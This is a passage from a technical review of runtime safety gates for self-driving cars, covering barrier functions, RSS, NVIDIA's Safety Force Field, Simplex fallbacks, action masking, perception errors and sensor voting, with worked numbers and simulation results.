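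The improved gate still rules out quite a lot of safe driving. In the paper's example, the car must stay four metres from the obstacle's centre, but a car heading straight for the obstacle must stay at least 7.7 metres away, whatever its speed. At walking pace it could stop safely from five metres, but the barrier excludes that state because h doesn't depend on speed. In simulation, the gate cut collisions by 99.4% to 100%. Some collisions presumably remained because the simulated car didn't move exactly as modelled.

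Engineers can find h more easily by learning it from data, but a learned h is harder to trust. Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* that a learned barrier may stop being valid once the machine leaves the conditions covered by the training data. Their monitor checks whether the barrier's value behaves as it should and raises an alarm when the evidence against it is strong enough. It limits the rate of false alarms and takes less than half a millisecond per step. However, the absence of an alarm doesn't prove that the barrier is valid, so a gate that relies on the monitor has statistical support rather than a proof.

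A further option is to have software derive the conditions. A control envelope lists, for each action, when a controller may choose it. If the gate checks the lorry example every T seconds, the envelope is:

- Full braking is always allowed.
- Holding speed is allowed if x ≥ vT + v²/(2b).
- Accelerating at a is allowed if x ≥ vT + ½aT² + (v + aT)²/(2b).

If the gate checks ten times a second, a car at 20 metres per second may hold its speed until it is 27 metres from the lorry, only two metres before the ideal point. Kabra and colleagues (2024) synthesise envelopes like this automatically and aim to make them as permissive as possible. The engineer supplies a model of the machine with the conditions left blank, and the software fills them in. Because the results are formulas, the gate doesn't have to store a grid. For a driver in one lane, these envelopes remove nearly all the loss of permissiveness,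 but a junction with several road users needs much more complicated conditions.

### NVIDIA's Safety Force Field

The chipmaker NVIDIA instead allows more manoeuvres by placing requirements on other road users. *An Introduction to the Safety Force Field* (Nistér, Lee and colleagues, 2019) gives each road user a safety procedure, which for a car means braking at a set minimum rate while going straight or following the lane. The car's claimed set is all the space and time it could occupy while braking at any rate from that minimum to its hardest possible. Before two claimed sets overlap, both road users must do at least as much to prevent the overlap as their safety procedures would.

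The proof depends on a claimed set never growing while the vehicle that claimed it carries out the safety procedure. If every vehicle starts the procedure before any sets overlap, the sets cannot overlap later, so the vehicles never touch.

For two cars that meet at 50 km/h, passive safety required the self-driving car to start braking when they were 42 metres apart. On a narrow street where their claimed sets would overlap, the Safety Force Field requires both cars to start braking when they are 28 metres apart, not counting reaction times. The distance is 14 metres shorter because the Safety Force Field relies on the other driver to brake. On a road with a lane for each direction, the claimed sets follow the lanes and don't overlap, so the cars can pass without slowing.

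The same reliance helps with merges. In slow, dense traffic, drivers often push diagonally into a lane until somebody lets them in. Nistér and colleagues note that a rule that checks lengthwise and sideways gaps separately forbids this, because the car isn't clear of the one behind in either direction. Their objection seems to apply to the rules of Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, which count cars as dangerously close when both gaps are too short. At 2 metres per second, the RSS formula with the values from the merging example requires an 11-metre space for a five-metre car, which is rare in a traffic jam. The Safety Force Field checks the two directions together, so the car can edge in.

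The Safety Force Field offers only a limited guarantee for turns across traffic. It prevents a car from turning straight into someone's path, but by itself it would let the car drive into a junction and stop there, because standing still is always allowed. NVIDIA leaves right of way to a separate layer of software, which also has to read signs and lights. Nistér and colleagues describe this kind of yielding as "more of a polite best effort". Pedestrians are also difficult, because the theory can model a careless pedestrian as someone who may run in any direction at full speed, but the car then behaves conservatively.

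### The freezing robot

The critics' best argument that a provably safe gate must be too restrictive comes from research on robots in crowds. Trautman and Krause (2010), in *Unfreezing the robot*, described how existing planners classify every way forward as unsafe once their surroundings become complex enough, so the robot stops. Trautman, Ma and colleagues, in *Robot navigation in dense human crowds*, call this a fundamental obstacle for classical planning methods.

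By a rough calculation, the free space in a crowd disappears within seconds. If people stand at random, one per square metre, and any of them may walk in any direction at 1.5 metres per second, their reachable sets cover 83% of the ground after half a second and more than 99.9% after a full second. With one person per 20 square metres, they cover 96% after three seconds. A planner that needs a guaranteed path across therefore finds none, although people cross such places all the time.

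Predicting each person more accurately doesn't fully solve this. If a dense group is walking towards the robot, a gap may open only when people step aside for it. A prediction that ignores how people respond to the robot won't show that gap, however accurate it is otherwise.

Trautman's own remedy is to model that response. In *Robot navigation in dense human crowds*, Trautman and colleagues argue that a robot can avoid freezing if it anticipates cooperation. An earlier conference paper of the same name reports that their cooperative planner performed about as well as people steering the robot by remote control, at densities near one person per square metre. Ignoring cooperation made the robot less safe as well as less useful. A planner without it behaved unsafely more than three times as often as the cooperative one, and a simple reactive planner failed above 0.55 people per square metre.

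This is good evidence for putting cooperation into the learned driver, but it would be a poor basis for a gate. The model predicts that people usually make room, but someone looking at a phone may not. It also takes a lot of computation. Trautman (2017), in *Sparse Interacting Gaussian Processes*, calculates that planning by sampling joint movements takes roughly 2^(2nT) samples for n people and T time steps, which is about 10¹⁵ for five people and five steps.

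With a stored escape, the gate doesn't need such a model. The car needs only enough room to stop, not a clear path across the square. At 1 metre per second, with a response time of 0.3 seconds and braking at 4 m/s², it stops within 43 centimetres, while a person walking towards it at 1.5 metres per second covers 83. It may therefore keep moving as long as it has about 1.3 metres free ahead. At 30 km/h it would need about 15 metres. People will mostly step aside as the car creeps forward, and the learned driver can rely on this, but the gate's proof doesn't depend on it. The gate proves only that the car will be at rest before anyone walking at up to 1.5 metres per second reaches it. Nobody has proved that the car will ever get across the square.

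The remaining option is to weaken the guarantee, as legal safety and the Safety Force Field do. The proof then doesn't cover crashes that begin when somebody breaks the assumed rules. Pek and Althoff criticise RSS for assuming that people follow common-sense rules, which they may not, but they are open to the same criticism because they assume that people obey traffic law.

Freezing is therefore a more serious problem on a motorway than in a crowd. In a crowd, the car can stop at any moment, so people's cooperation affects only how soon it arrives. A car merging at 30 metres per second cannot safely stop halfway into the lane. If traffic leaves no 178-metre gap, the gate has to keep the car on the slip road or rely on the driver behind to make room.

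## Connecting the gate to the learned driver

When the network proposes an unsafe action, a gate can hand control to a simpler program or substitute a similar safe action. Alternatively, it can remove unsafe actions from the network's options beforehand. All three designs can use the same safety rule, but the car will drive quite differently under each.

### Handling a rejected lane change

Suppose a self-driving car is following a lorry on a motorway at 25 metres per second, and its network proposes to overtake. In the left lane, another car is 110 metres behind, travelling at 30 metres per second. With the values from the merging example, the RSS formula requires a gap of 120 metres, so the gate rejects the lane change.

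In the Simplex architecture, the gate then switches from the network to a simpler fallback controller. *On Using Real-Time Reachability for the Safety Assurance of Machine Learning Controllers* (Musau, Hamilton and colleagues) compares this to a driving instructor's car with two sets of controls, where the student drives as long as the instructor can still intervene. If the fallback is to brake to a stop, the car brakes on a motorway because of a lane change it never began. A better fallback keeps the car in its lane behind the lorry. Pek and Althoff's stored fail-safe trajectories allow something similar, because the car can continue on its last approved plan. The passengers lose about half a minute waiting for the other car to pass and leave room to pull out behind it.

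For this design, the builder has to prove that the fallback keeps the guarantee from every state in which the gate might switch to it, and that the gate always switches in time, but doesn't have to prove anything about the network. The drawback is that the fallback may keep control for longer than necessary. To stop the car from flipping between controllers, Musau and colleagues return control to the network only after its commands have passed the check for 1.25 seconds. A network that kept proposing the same lane change would not regain control until the gap was long enough.

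Another design replaces the proposal with the nearest allowed action. This is easy when the action is a single number, such as brake pressure. In *Safe Deep Neural Network-driven Autonomous Vehicles Using Software Safety Cages* (2019), Kuutti, Bowden and colleagues set a minimum braking level for each level of danger and applied either that minimum or the network's own braking, whichever was harder. Gates based on control barrier functions often work similarly.

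Someone has to define what "nearest" means for a whole trajectory. *SafetyNet* (Vitelli, Chang and colleagues, 2021) generates a set of trajectories that follow the lane while holding speed, keeping a distance or making an emergency stop. It discards those that fail its checks and picks the one closest, point by point, to the network's proposal. If the network had planned to speed up and overtake a lorry, the nearest allowed trajectory might safely but pointlessly speed up towards the lorry without changing lanes, until the following-distance rule stopped it.

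The builder has to prove that the gate's replacement action is safe, because an action can be close to a good one and still be unsafe. For example, if one safe path passes an obstacle on the left and another passes it on the right, the path halfway between them runs straight into it. The builder also has to prove that the gate can always find an allowed action.

The last design, called action masking, lets the network choose only from allowed actions. Suppose the network assigns a probability of 60% to changing lanes, 25% to following the lorry, 10% to easing off and 5% to braking hard. The gate removes the lane change, so the car follows the lorry. A Simplex gate that fell back on hard braking would have chosen the action with the lowest probability.

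The builder must prove that every action left on the list is safe and that the list is never empty. Masking works best with a short list of actions, which makes the choices coarse. "Change lanes" could stand for thousands of trajectories, and the gate must reject it if even one is unsafe. A network trained without the mask may also be bad at ranking its second and third choices. Training with the mask should help, and Oh and colleagues proved that a driver trained behind a perfect gate can do as well as the best safe driver. But such a driver may see few dangerous situations in training, so it would probably depend heavily on the gate.

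### Turning a proof into running code

ModelPlex, which Fulton and Platzer use in their work on learning controllers, derives a check for the real car from a proof about a model of it. The engineer writes the model in differential dynamic logic as a loop in which the controller chooses an acceleration and the car then moves according to the equations of motion for at most T seconds. The model's controller may choose any acceleration that meets a stated condition, and the theorem is that no collision occurs however many times the loop repeats.

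ModelPlex turns the model into an arithmetic formula relating the values before and after each decision, so the gate can check a decision without inspecting the network. If the real car's values satisfy the formula, the model's controller could have made the same decision, so the proof covers that decision.

In Fulton and Platzer's example, a car drives towards a stationary obstacle, and disturbances may change its acceleration by up to D. If its brakes deliver B, it may accelerate at A only if the distance x to the obstacle satisfies

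x > vT + ½(A + D)T² + (v + (A + D)T)² / (2(B − D))

At 20 metres per second, with checks ten times a second, A = 2 m/s² and B = 8 m/s², the car needs 27.5 metres without disturbances and 31.5 metres if D is 1 m/s². Fulton and Platzer reject the idea of ignoring disturbances that occur only 5% of the time, because they may still occur on a long drive.

The formula uses exact numbers, but computers round them. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, 2025) describes a tool, VeriPhy, that generates the monitoring program with provably correct arithmetic. The paper's experiments used a simpler Python version that lacks this guarantee.

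Prebet and colleagues also ran into a more basic problem with a simulator in which a network chooses between braking, holding speed and accelerating. In the version that came with the task, "brake" meant lowering a target speed by one step. If the car was travelling at 10 metres per second with a target of 20, braking changed the target to 15 and the car sped up. A gate that relied on the name of the command would have let the car accelerate when only braking was safe. They trained new networks that set the acceleration directly.

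### When the world departs from the model

ModelPlex can also produce a monitor that checks whether the car moves as the model predicts. Suppose the car in the example brakes at 8 m/s² for a tenth of a second. Its speed should fall from 20 metres per second to between 19.1 and 19.3. If it only falls to 19.6, the brakes are delivering half the expected force, perhaps because the road is icy. The monitor detects this, but at half the braking force the car needs 50 metres to stop instead of 25, and it may already be too close to stop in time.

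When observed motion doesn't match the model's predictions, Fulton and Platzer's masking method, Justified Speculative Control, lifts all limits on the learned driver's actions because the proof no longer shows which ones are safe. They add a reward for reducing the mismatch, and report that this quickly brought the learner back to conditions the model covers. The guarantee doesn't hold until then. Lifting all limits may be reasonable for a robot learning in a simulator, but a car on an icy road should surely keep its rule against accelerating towards an obstacle, even without a proof.

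Another of their algorithms keeps several models and allows only actions that are safe under every model the observations haven't yet ruled out. With one model for dry roads and one for ice, the car would leave enough room for ice until its braking showed that the road was dry. This is more cautious than choosing a single region from weather reports, as Koopman and colleagues propose, but it still requires one of the models to be right.

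Even a simulator can be hard to model. When Prebet and colleagues tried the full physics check, the simulator differed so much from its written specification that the check would have switched off the masking in most states. They replaced it with a looser check of whether the car was in a state covered by the proof. Anyone building a gate for real roads would face the same choice between a strict check that may keep suspending the guarantee and a loose one that may leave it in place when it doesn't hold.

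### When stopping is the wrong response

The proof of the following-distance rule shows only that braking prevents a collision with the car in front. Suppose two cars are travelling at 30 metres per second, 30 metres apart, and a gate makes the leading car brake at 8 m/s². If the driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to respond and then also brakes at 8 m/s², the cars collide at a closing speed of 43 km/h. If the gate had braked at 4 m/s² and the driver behind had responded in the same way, the cars would have stayed more than 20 metres apart.

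Under RSS, the driver behind is responsible for a rear-end collision, but the passengers in both cars may be hurt. The most permissive gate increases this risk because it waits until full braking is the only safe action left. A gate that steps in earlier can brake gently, but it interrupts the network more often.

A stopped car may also be in a dangerous place, so some self-driving cars try to pull over after a crash. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about six metres. According to Cruise's recall notice the following month, the software had misclassified the crash as a side impact, so the car tried to move out of traffic instead of staying put.

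The incident shows that a proof that pulling over is safe would have to assume nobody is under or against the car. Cruise never published such a proof, so the incident doesn't refute one. A rule against moving with a person that close would have kept the car still, provided its software still registered her. The fallback therefore depends on perception after a crash that may have made it unreliable.

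Stopping can cause trouble too. On 20 December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's driverless cars stopped at junctions and held up traffic, and the company suspended its service. Waymo said its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that they should go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the requests came so close together that a backlog formed. If staff could answer 20 requests a minute and 40 arrived each minute, 200 cars would be waiting after ten minutes, and the newest would wait another ten.

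These stalls are poor evidence that provable gates leave cars unable to move. Waymo's cars have an onboard layer that validates trajectories, but nothing in the company's explanation suggests that this layer stopped them. The stalls are better evidence that a stationary car can do harm. Each car in a fleet could be proved not to cause a collision while stopped, yet together the cars could still block a fire engine. Many cars also stopped at the same time for the same reason, which a proof about one car doesn't cover. A gate whose right-of-way rules assume working signals would need another proved rule for signals that have lost power, or it would stop the whole fleet in the next power cut.

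### Driving with and without a gate

Researchers testing gated networks have differed a lot in what they proved. Prebet and colleagues derived their gate from a safety proof. Musau and colleagues used a provably sound check with an unproved fallback. Kuutti and colleagues tuned their thresholds by hand, and Vitelli and colleagues wrote a set of plausible checks. The last two studies are now mainly of historical interest because driving networks have improved greatly. *AutoAgent0* (October 2026) tests a rule-based checker on recent networks and adds a language model that searches for an alternative when the checker rejects every proposal.

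These are the main results, all from simulation:

| Experiment | Gate | Collisions | Progress and interventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kuutti and colleagues, small network | Minimum braking | 6 without the gate, 0 with it, in 10 hours each | Average time gap 1.88 s in both cases; 360 interventions lasting 14.4 s in total |
| Vitelli and colleagues | Nearest trajectory that passes the checks | 91.5 per 1,000 miles without, 4.6 with | Episodes of overly passive driving rose from 213.9 to 277.0 per 1,000 miles |
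| Musau and colleagues | Simplex | 93 in 1,440 runs with the gate | Network in control 9% to 83% of the time on a track with obstacles |
| Prebet and colleagues, front car braking hard | Simplex or masking | 996 in 1,000 runs without, 0 with | Average reward rose from 5.4 to 16.5 |
| *AutoAgent0*, checker only | Veto, then braking | 0.445 per route without, 0.095 with | Successful routes fell from 63.4% to 60.0% |
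| *AutoAgent0*, full system | Veto, then a search for another manoeuvre | 0.445 per route without, 0.145 with | Successful routes rose from 63.4% to 83.4%; about 20 recovery attempts per kilometre |

The result from Prebet and colleagues is the most favourable to proved gates, because the gate prevented every crash and improved the driving. But the network was very bad at this task because the other cars in its training had rarely braked hard, so it hadn't learned to respond. The result doesn't show how much the gate would hinder a good driver. Kuutti and colleagues give a hint, since their larger network had no collisions in ten hours and the gate never intervened. However, the front car in their tests never braked harder than 6 m/s².

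Vitelli and colleagues also drove their gated car in downtown San Francisco. Their software compares the planned trajectory with a prediction of where everyone else will go, so it can approve a dangerous action if the prediction is wrong. Their simulated collision rate isn't comparable with human crash rates, because it counts coming within five centimetres of the road's edge as a collision, and the other road users could only change speed. Still, the experiment shows the usual trade-off, with collisions falling by 95% while the car more often lagged behind the human driver whose route it was repeating.

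Musau and colleagues drove a one-tenth-scale racing car and checked whether it could hit anything within the next second. More than half of the 93 collisions happened at the highest speed with networks trained by imitation, and a longer look-ahead prevented them in later runs. A Simplex gate guarantees safety only if every part is proved. In this one, the check was sound, but the fallback had no proof, and the car could enter a state from which every path led to a crash.

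The physical car had no collisions in 80 runs. But the network was in control only 9% to 26% of the time on average, depending on the network and settings. Most of the track was less than a metre wide, and the check assumed the steering would stay fixed for the whole second. On a narrow bend, almost any fixed steering angle leads into a wall. The critics' complaint clearly applies to this gate, although a check that predicted the network's next steering commands would be less restrictive.

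### A safety rule that another program can overrule

*AutoAgent0* shows why the gate's connection to the learned driver matters as much as its safety rule. One of the paper's comparison systems used RSS to request braking when the car was too close to something. The braking plan replaced the network's plan only if it scored higher on a formula combining safety, lane keeping and progress. In one scene with animals crossing the road, RSS requested braking, but the network's plan scored higher, so the car drove on. It braked later but still hit the animals.

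The scoring formula could overrule RSS in this experiment, so the results don't show that RSS fails as a gate. Even in this weak form, RSS reduced the share of successful routes from 63.8% to 55.6%, although a broader driving score rose from 66.7 to 69.5. We can't tell from this experiment how a strict RSS veto would have performed, but it would probably have prevented more collisions and left more cars stuck.

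The full *AutoAgent0* system deals with stuck cars by searching for other manoeuvres, such as reversing to make room and then driving around the obstacle. This helps in the critics' worst cases, where the gate rejects everything and the car just waits. With the same improved perception, braking whenever the checker rejected every plan led to success on 74.0% of routes and 0.050 collisions per route. The search raised the success rate to 83.4% but nearly tripled collisions, to 0.145 per route. The checker must approve each manoeuvre, but nobody has proved that those it approves are safe. The language model also takes seconds to respond, so the car needs a safe way to wait in the meantime.

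### Gates based on estimated risk

*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) estimates how likely the car is to stay safe, instead of checking whether it can still avoid a crash. Its monitor sorts driving situations into coarse categories and learns from recorded drives how often the car moves from one category to another. It raises an alarm when the estimated probability of staying safe falls below a threshold.

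With a threshold of 30%, the monitor raised no false alarms in safe cases. But in one scenario that ended in a collision, it gave only 0.34 seconds of warning, and a car at 50 km/h travels less than five metres in that time. At 50%, it gave 1.76 seconds of warning but raised false alarms in 75% of safe cases. At 70%, it gave almost 24 seconds of warning but raised an alarm in every safe case. Another collision was easier to predict, and the monitor gave over 12 seconds of warning at the lowest threshold.

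These figures show a sharp trade-off for this monitor, but they provide little evidence about provable rules. The experiment measured warnings, not avoided crashes, and used only 30 recorded drives per scenario. Wang and colleagues calculate that even a modest statistical guarantee would need between 185 and 1,016 drives.

Their tests with simulated household robots do compare different responses to the same kind of alarm. At a strict threshold, halting the robot reduced unsafe behaviour from 41% to 3% of tasks, but completed tasks fell from 59% to 10%. Asking the robot to reconsider left 14% of tasks unsafe and 48% completed. As with the lane change, a gate reduces performance much less if the learned system can propose an alternative.

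Some recent driving networks also describe their plans in words, so a monitor can check whether the trajectory matches the description. Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026), in *Drive the Thoughts*, examined 100 cases in which the stated reasoning was sound and found that the trajectory didn't match it in 26. Seven of those 26 trajectories were unsafe, compared with two of the 74 that matched. A mismatch is a useful warning sign, but their monitors often raise false alarms, and a dangerous plan can still match its description. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) still lists safety assurance during driving as one of the field's open challenges.

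### Proving the network safe without a gate

A builder could avoid interventions by proving that the network always follows the rule. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) introduced a way to do this for trips of any length. Its running example is a cruise controller following a car that drives at constant speed. In April 2025, Prebet and colleagues applied the method to a harder case, in which the front car may brake or accelerate at any moment.

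The first proof covers one straight lane and one other car, either ahead or behind. If the other car is ahead, the rule requires the self-driving car to always be able to brake in time. If it is behind, the self-driving car must be able to speed up enough to stay clear. The proof allows the reaction time and braking force to vary within limits. A computer checked all the proofs in about three minutes. The proofs assume the car always knows exactly where the other car is and how fast it is going, and they don't cover lane changes, junctions or pedestrians.

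The next step was to search for any state covered by the proof in which the network would choose a forbidden action. If no such state existed, the network could drive without a gate in this simple world. The first network failed because a 3.6-hour search found 14,917 regions containing such states. From examples in these regions, the simulator produced 538 crashes in ordinary traffic and 3,593 when the front car braked hard.

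Prebet and colleagues then trained a smaller network, with two layers of 16 units, and showed it much more emergency braking. Although it had no crashes in 1,000 test runs behind a braking car, the search found 11,059 unsafe regions in 1.9 hours, and examples from those regions led to 8,713 crashes behind a braking car.

In a few of these cases, the simulated car crashed even when it braked as the rule required, which seemed to contradict the theorem. These false collisions occurred because the simulator moved the cars in steps that were too coarse. They disappeared with finer steps, while almost all of the network's own crashes remained.

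The 2025 work proved a driving rule and produced a gate that enforces it, but didn't prove either network safe. Checking whether a network is safe often takes less time than listing every unsafe region, but the computing time grows exponentially with the size of the network. The second network had 32 units in its two layers, while the camera-based network on Musau and colleagues' model car has about 1.6 million adjustable numbers. For networks of that size, a builder who wants a proof still needs a gate, though searching a smaller network for unsafe regions can supply dangerous examples that its training lacked.

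## Proving safety when the car may misperceive the road

The gates described so far mostly base their calculations on a list of objects, each with a position and a speed. On many cars, neural networks produce this list, and the gate's proof assumes that the list is correct. If the list is wrong, a sound gate can calculate correctly and still approve an action that kills someone.

### A missing van and a misplaced car

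Suppose a self-driving car is travelling at 30 metres per second, with the braking and reaction values from the original motorway example. A broken-down van stands in its lane 80 metres ahead, and the perception software doesn't detect it. The nearest object the software does detect is a car 150 metres ahead, also travelling at 30 metres per second, which has already driven round the van. The gate requires a gap of only 69.9 metres behind that car, so it would even let the learned driver accelerate. For a stationary van, the same formula requires 126 metres, so the gate would have braked at once if the software had detected it. If the software first detects the van at 40 metres, the car still hits it at over 70 km/h, even with full braking at 8 m/s².

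A smaller error can also make an unsafe gap pass the check. Suppose the car ahead is 64 metres away, but the software estimates 70.4 metres, 10% too far. The gate approves the gap. If the car ahead then brakes at 8 m/s² and the rear car brakes at only the required 4 m/s², they collide at roughly 25 km/h.

A margin can fix this second problem. If the measured gap may be too long by a fraction ε, and the measured speed u of the front car may be too high by δ, the gate should require

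measured gap ≥ (1 + ε) × d(v, u − δ)

where d is the safe distance for those two speeds. With errors of up to 10% in distance and 1 metre per second in speed, the required gap grows from 69.9 to 80.9 metres. A lane full of such cars would carry about 1,260 an hour instead of 1,440, which is a noticeable loss on top of the one the braking values already cause.

Several versions of RSS work this way. *Formal Modelling of Safety Architecture for Responsibility-Aware Autonomous Vehicle via Event-B Refinement* (2024) leaves perception errors out of its case studies, but it explains how to derive a margin from an assumed difference between an object's perceived and true positions. Hasuo points to work on RSS rules that tolerate such errors, and to proposals that use a network's confidence scores or look for disagreements between sensors.

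A margin along the road doesn't help if the software puts an object in the wrong lane. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe a stopped vehicle 150 metres ahead of a car doing 30 metres per second. The car must start braking at 3 m/s² if the vehicle is in its lane, but doesn't need to brake hard if the vehicle is on the roadside. The two positions may be only five metres apart, so an error of less than 3.5% of the distance is enough to confuse them. They therefore measure an object's sideways position from the lane markings rather than from the car.

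A safety margin can't account for the undetected van, because the car has no measured gap to enlarge. In *Perception Simplex*, Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022) looked at four fatal crashes of partly or fully automated cars that had public investigation reports. In three of them, the software failed to detect a lorry, a trailer or the crash cushion at the end of a barrier. In the fourth, it kept changing its classification of a pedestrian and ended up ignoring her. They note that these failures didn't necessarily cause the crashes.

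A more sensitive detector would miss fewer objects but produce more false detections, and the car would brake for those too. The dilemma therefore applies to perception as well as to the driving rules.

### Dietterich's argument about the open world

In a comment on Manheim's post, Tom Dietterich argued that nobody can remove this weakness completely. Manheim had proposed treating perception like any other component, with a measured failure rate. Dietterich called this the standard playbook of safety engineering and said it works well for known hazards, such as failing brakes or landing gear. Perception is harder because the software must also accurately estimate its own uncertainty, so that the controller can be cautious when necessary.

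Dietterich distinguishes two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty is the random variation that remains in familiar conditions, for example in the measured distance to an ordinary car on a clear day. He considers this a solved problem. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the system hasn't learned, including objects unlike anything in its training data.

The software has to recognise that a kind of object is new before it can be cautious about it. Statistical methods can do this if the network's internal representation, the numbers it computes from an image, separates unfamiliar things from familiar ones. Dietterich believes that nobody can guarantee this separation. If a network turns the white side of an overturned lorry into almost the same numbers as a bright sky, no later check on those numbers can tell them apart. He thinks the best anyone can do is make the representation capture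 all known variation, and suggests using large vision models trained on very broad data.

Prediction has the same problem. A car may meet toddlers, deer, kangaroos and people on vehicles invented after it was trained. Dietterich concludes that we cannot prove safety in an open world, because a proof would need a perfect account of what the system doesn't know.

In *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023), Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues are similarly pessimistic about existing methods and propose statistical guarantees instead. They measure a network's error rate by weighting each possible input by how often it will occur in use. This works for ordinary traffic, but nobody can estimate how often an object will appear if they haven't thought of it.

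Manheim agreed with the general claim but denied that it affects the narrow task of designing cars that don't cause accidents. He compared this task to computer security, where engineers can prove that a program is free of known technical flaws even though a fraudster may still trick someone into revealing a password. He argued that requiring engineers to prevent such fraud first would delay progress on the technical flaws. He also said he supports research on how to reason when every hypothesis being considered may be false.

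The analogy works for a pedestrian who leaps out from behind a van, since the car can't control that person's behaviour, but it works less well for perception. A car that hits a stationary lorry because its software has never encountered an overturned one has caused the crash in any ordinary sense, so even Manheim's narrow task includes the open world. His best defence is that the failure rate of perception always limited his guarantee. But someone then has to measure that rate, and Dietterich argues that measurements in known conditions don't cover unknown ones.

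Dietterich proposed renaming the field "provable safety modulo assumptions", stating the assumptions explicitly and measuring progress by how far researchers can shrink them. Manheim took the words he added to his title from this proposal. It is a sensible compromise, because engineers can replace the assumption that the object list is correct with one that is weaker or easier to test.

### Three sensors and a majority vote

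RSS assumes instead that different sensors rarely fail at the same moment. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want the probability of a dangerous sensing mistake to be at most 10⁻⁹ per hour. Testing one system to that standard would take more than 10⁹ hours of driving, which they compare to recording 3.3 million cars for a year. They propose building three subsystems independently, each with a different technology. Each one classifies the situation as dangerous or not, and the car follows the majority.

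The car then misses a danger only if at least two subsystems miss it. Suppose each does so with probability at most p per hour, and for any two of them

P(both miss) ≤ c × p²

where c = 1 is enough if their mistakes are independent. There are three pairs of subsystems, so the probability of a miss is at most 3cp². The same bound applies to ghosts, which makes 6cp² in total. With c = 1, the target of 10⁻⁹ requires p to be about 1.3 × 10⁻⁵, or one mistake in 77,000 hours. Engineers can test each subsystem for that with roughly 10⁵ hours of recordings, ten thousand times less than before.

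The arithmetic is correct, but the result depends heavily on c. Suppose 1% of each subsystem's mistakes coincide with a mistake by any given other subsystem, perhaps because both do badly in the same snowstorm. Then c is about 775, and the bound rises to almost 8 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. Engineers wouldn't see this in the 10⁵ hours of recordings, because a subsystem that meets its target makes only one or two mistakes in that time. To confirm directly that double mistakes are rare enough, they would need billions of hours of recordings, and the method was meant to avoid collecting that many.

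The paper instead argues from how the sensors work that their errors are independent. Radar copes with bad weather but may react to irrelevant metal objects, while cameras have the opposite weaknesses. Fog and snow impair both cameras and lidar, but according to the paper, cameras would miss objects while lidar would report objects that aren't there, which count as different mistakes.

This last claim is doubtful, because fog also weakens the laser beam. Bansal and colleagues give a rule of thumb that haze cuts lidar range tenfold and dense fog a hundredfold, so a lidar that reaches 75 metres on a clear day could miss much the same objects as the camera. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also argue that an impaired lidar will make the car drive slowly, which helps as long as the software recognises the impairment.

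*Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?* (2021) provides more evidence of shared mistakes. It examined neural networks that did the same task, including some that viewed three-dimensional digits from different directions. It concludes that their errors can't be assumed to be independent, but cautions that the findings don't directly apply to sensors as different as cameras and radar.

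*Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes faults that redundancy may not catch. A calibration error can shift the measured positions of objects while each sensor still appears to work, and a software fault can freeze or delay sensor data before the car combines it. If the car is travelling at 30 metres per second, data that is half a second old puts a stationary object ahead 15 metres too far away. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) points out that different kinds of sensor provide only some of the same information. Only a camera can tell a red light from a green one, so the car can't check the colour by majority vote among three kinds of sensor.

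Voting is still useful, even if it doesn't get close to 10⁻⁹. According to *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025), BMW's Personal Pilot L3, which drives by itself in limited conditions, checks safety constraints separately for each kind of sensor. It switches to a fallback trajectory if at least two of these constraints are violated, which reduces both missed objects and needless emergency stops. Weast, in *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach*, counts only perception mistakes that would change what RSS requires the car to do, so missing something 50 metres off the road doesn't count.

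### Evidence that a small program can check

Jackson and colleagues' redesigned monitor works without the object list. In their scheme, called certified control, the main driving software must send the monitor a certificate with each proposed action. The certificate contains sensor readings that support the action, and the sensor signs them cryptographically so that faulty software cannot alter them. Checking this evidence can be simple even if selecting it takes very complicated software.

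To drive straight ahead, the car submits lidar points to the monitor. Each point is physical evidence that nothing solid stood between the sensor and the place where the laser pulse bounced back. The monitor checks that the points are far enough away, span the whole lane and leave no large gaps between them. With one setting, this rules out obstacles wider than 3.5 centimetres at 3.7 metres, and wider than 90 centimetres at 96 metres, which is the stopping distance at 70 miles per hour. At that distance, the check would rule out a car but not a motorcycle. A stricter setting needs more points and takes longer to check.

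Jackson and colleagues tested this on a one-tenth-scale car. They dropped confetti in front of it to imitate snow. The driving software filtered out the reflections from the confetti and submitted the remaining points to the monitor, which correctly accepted them. The researchers then made the software wrongly filter out plastic cables, which represented fallen branches. This left a gap in the evidence, so the monitor rejected the submission. The monitor had 82 lines of code, and the software that prepared the certificates had 2,231.

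The monitor therefore doesn't need to recognize snow, and it would also stop the car for any large enough object, even one that nobody had thought of. This is a good partial answer to Dietterich. However, the monitor can't distinguish a paper bag from a rock, and it may miss a thin horizontal bar, such as a car park barrier, that falls between two rows of laser beams. The certificate also shows only that the space is free now, so the gate still needs rules for what may move into it. Jackson and colleagues suggest adding the RSS rules.

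Their lane certificate contains a camera image and the curves that the software takes for lane lines. The monitor checks that the curves are parallel and the right distance apart, and that they match bright edges in the image. On recordings from cars using openpilot, an open-source driving system, the monitor caught several errors, all of which openpilot corrected by itself within seconds. It also rejected some frames in which the paint was faded or queuing cars hid the lines, and a car that stopped every time this happened would be of little use in a city.

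Another version also requires lidar points on the lane lines to lie on the ground. This requirement was a response to a video of a Tesla nearly hitting a concrete barrier, apparently because its software had mistaken a band of sunlight on the barrier for a lane line. In a test with one line of tape on the floor and the other on a raised platform, the monitor correctly rejected them. But the monitor relies on the main software's unchecked calculation of where the ground is.

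### A simpler detector for the gate

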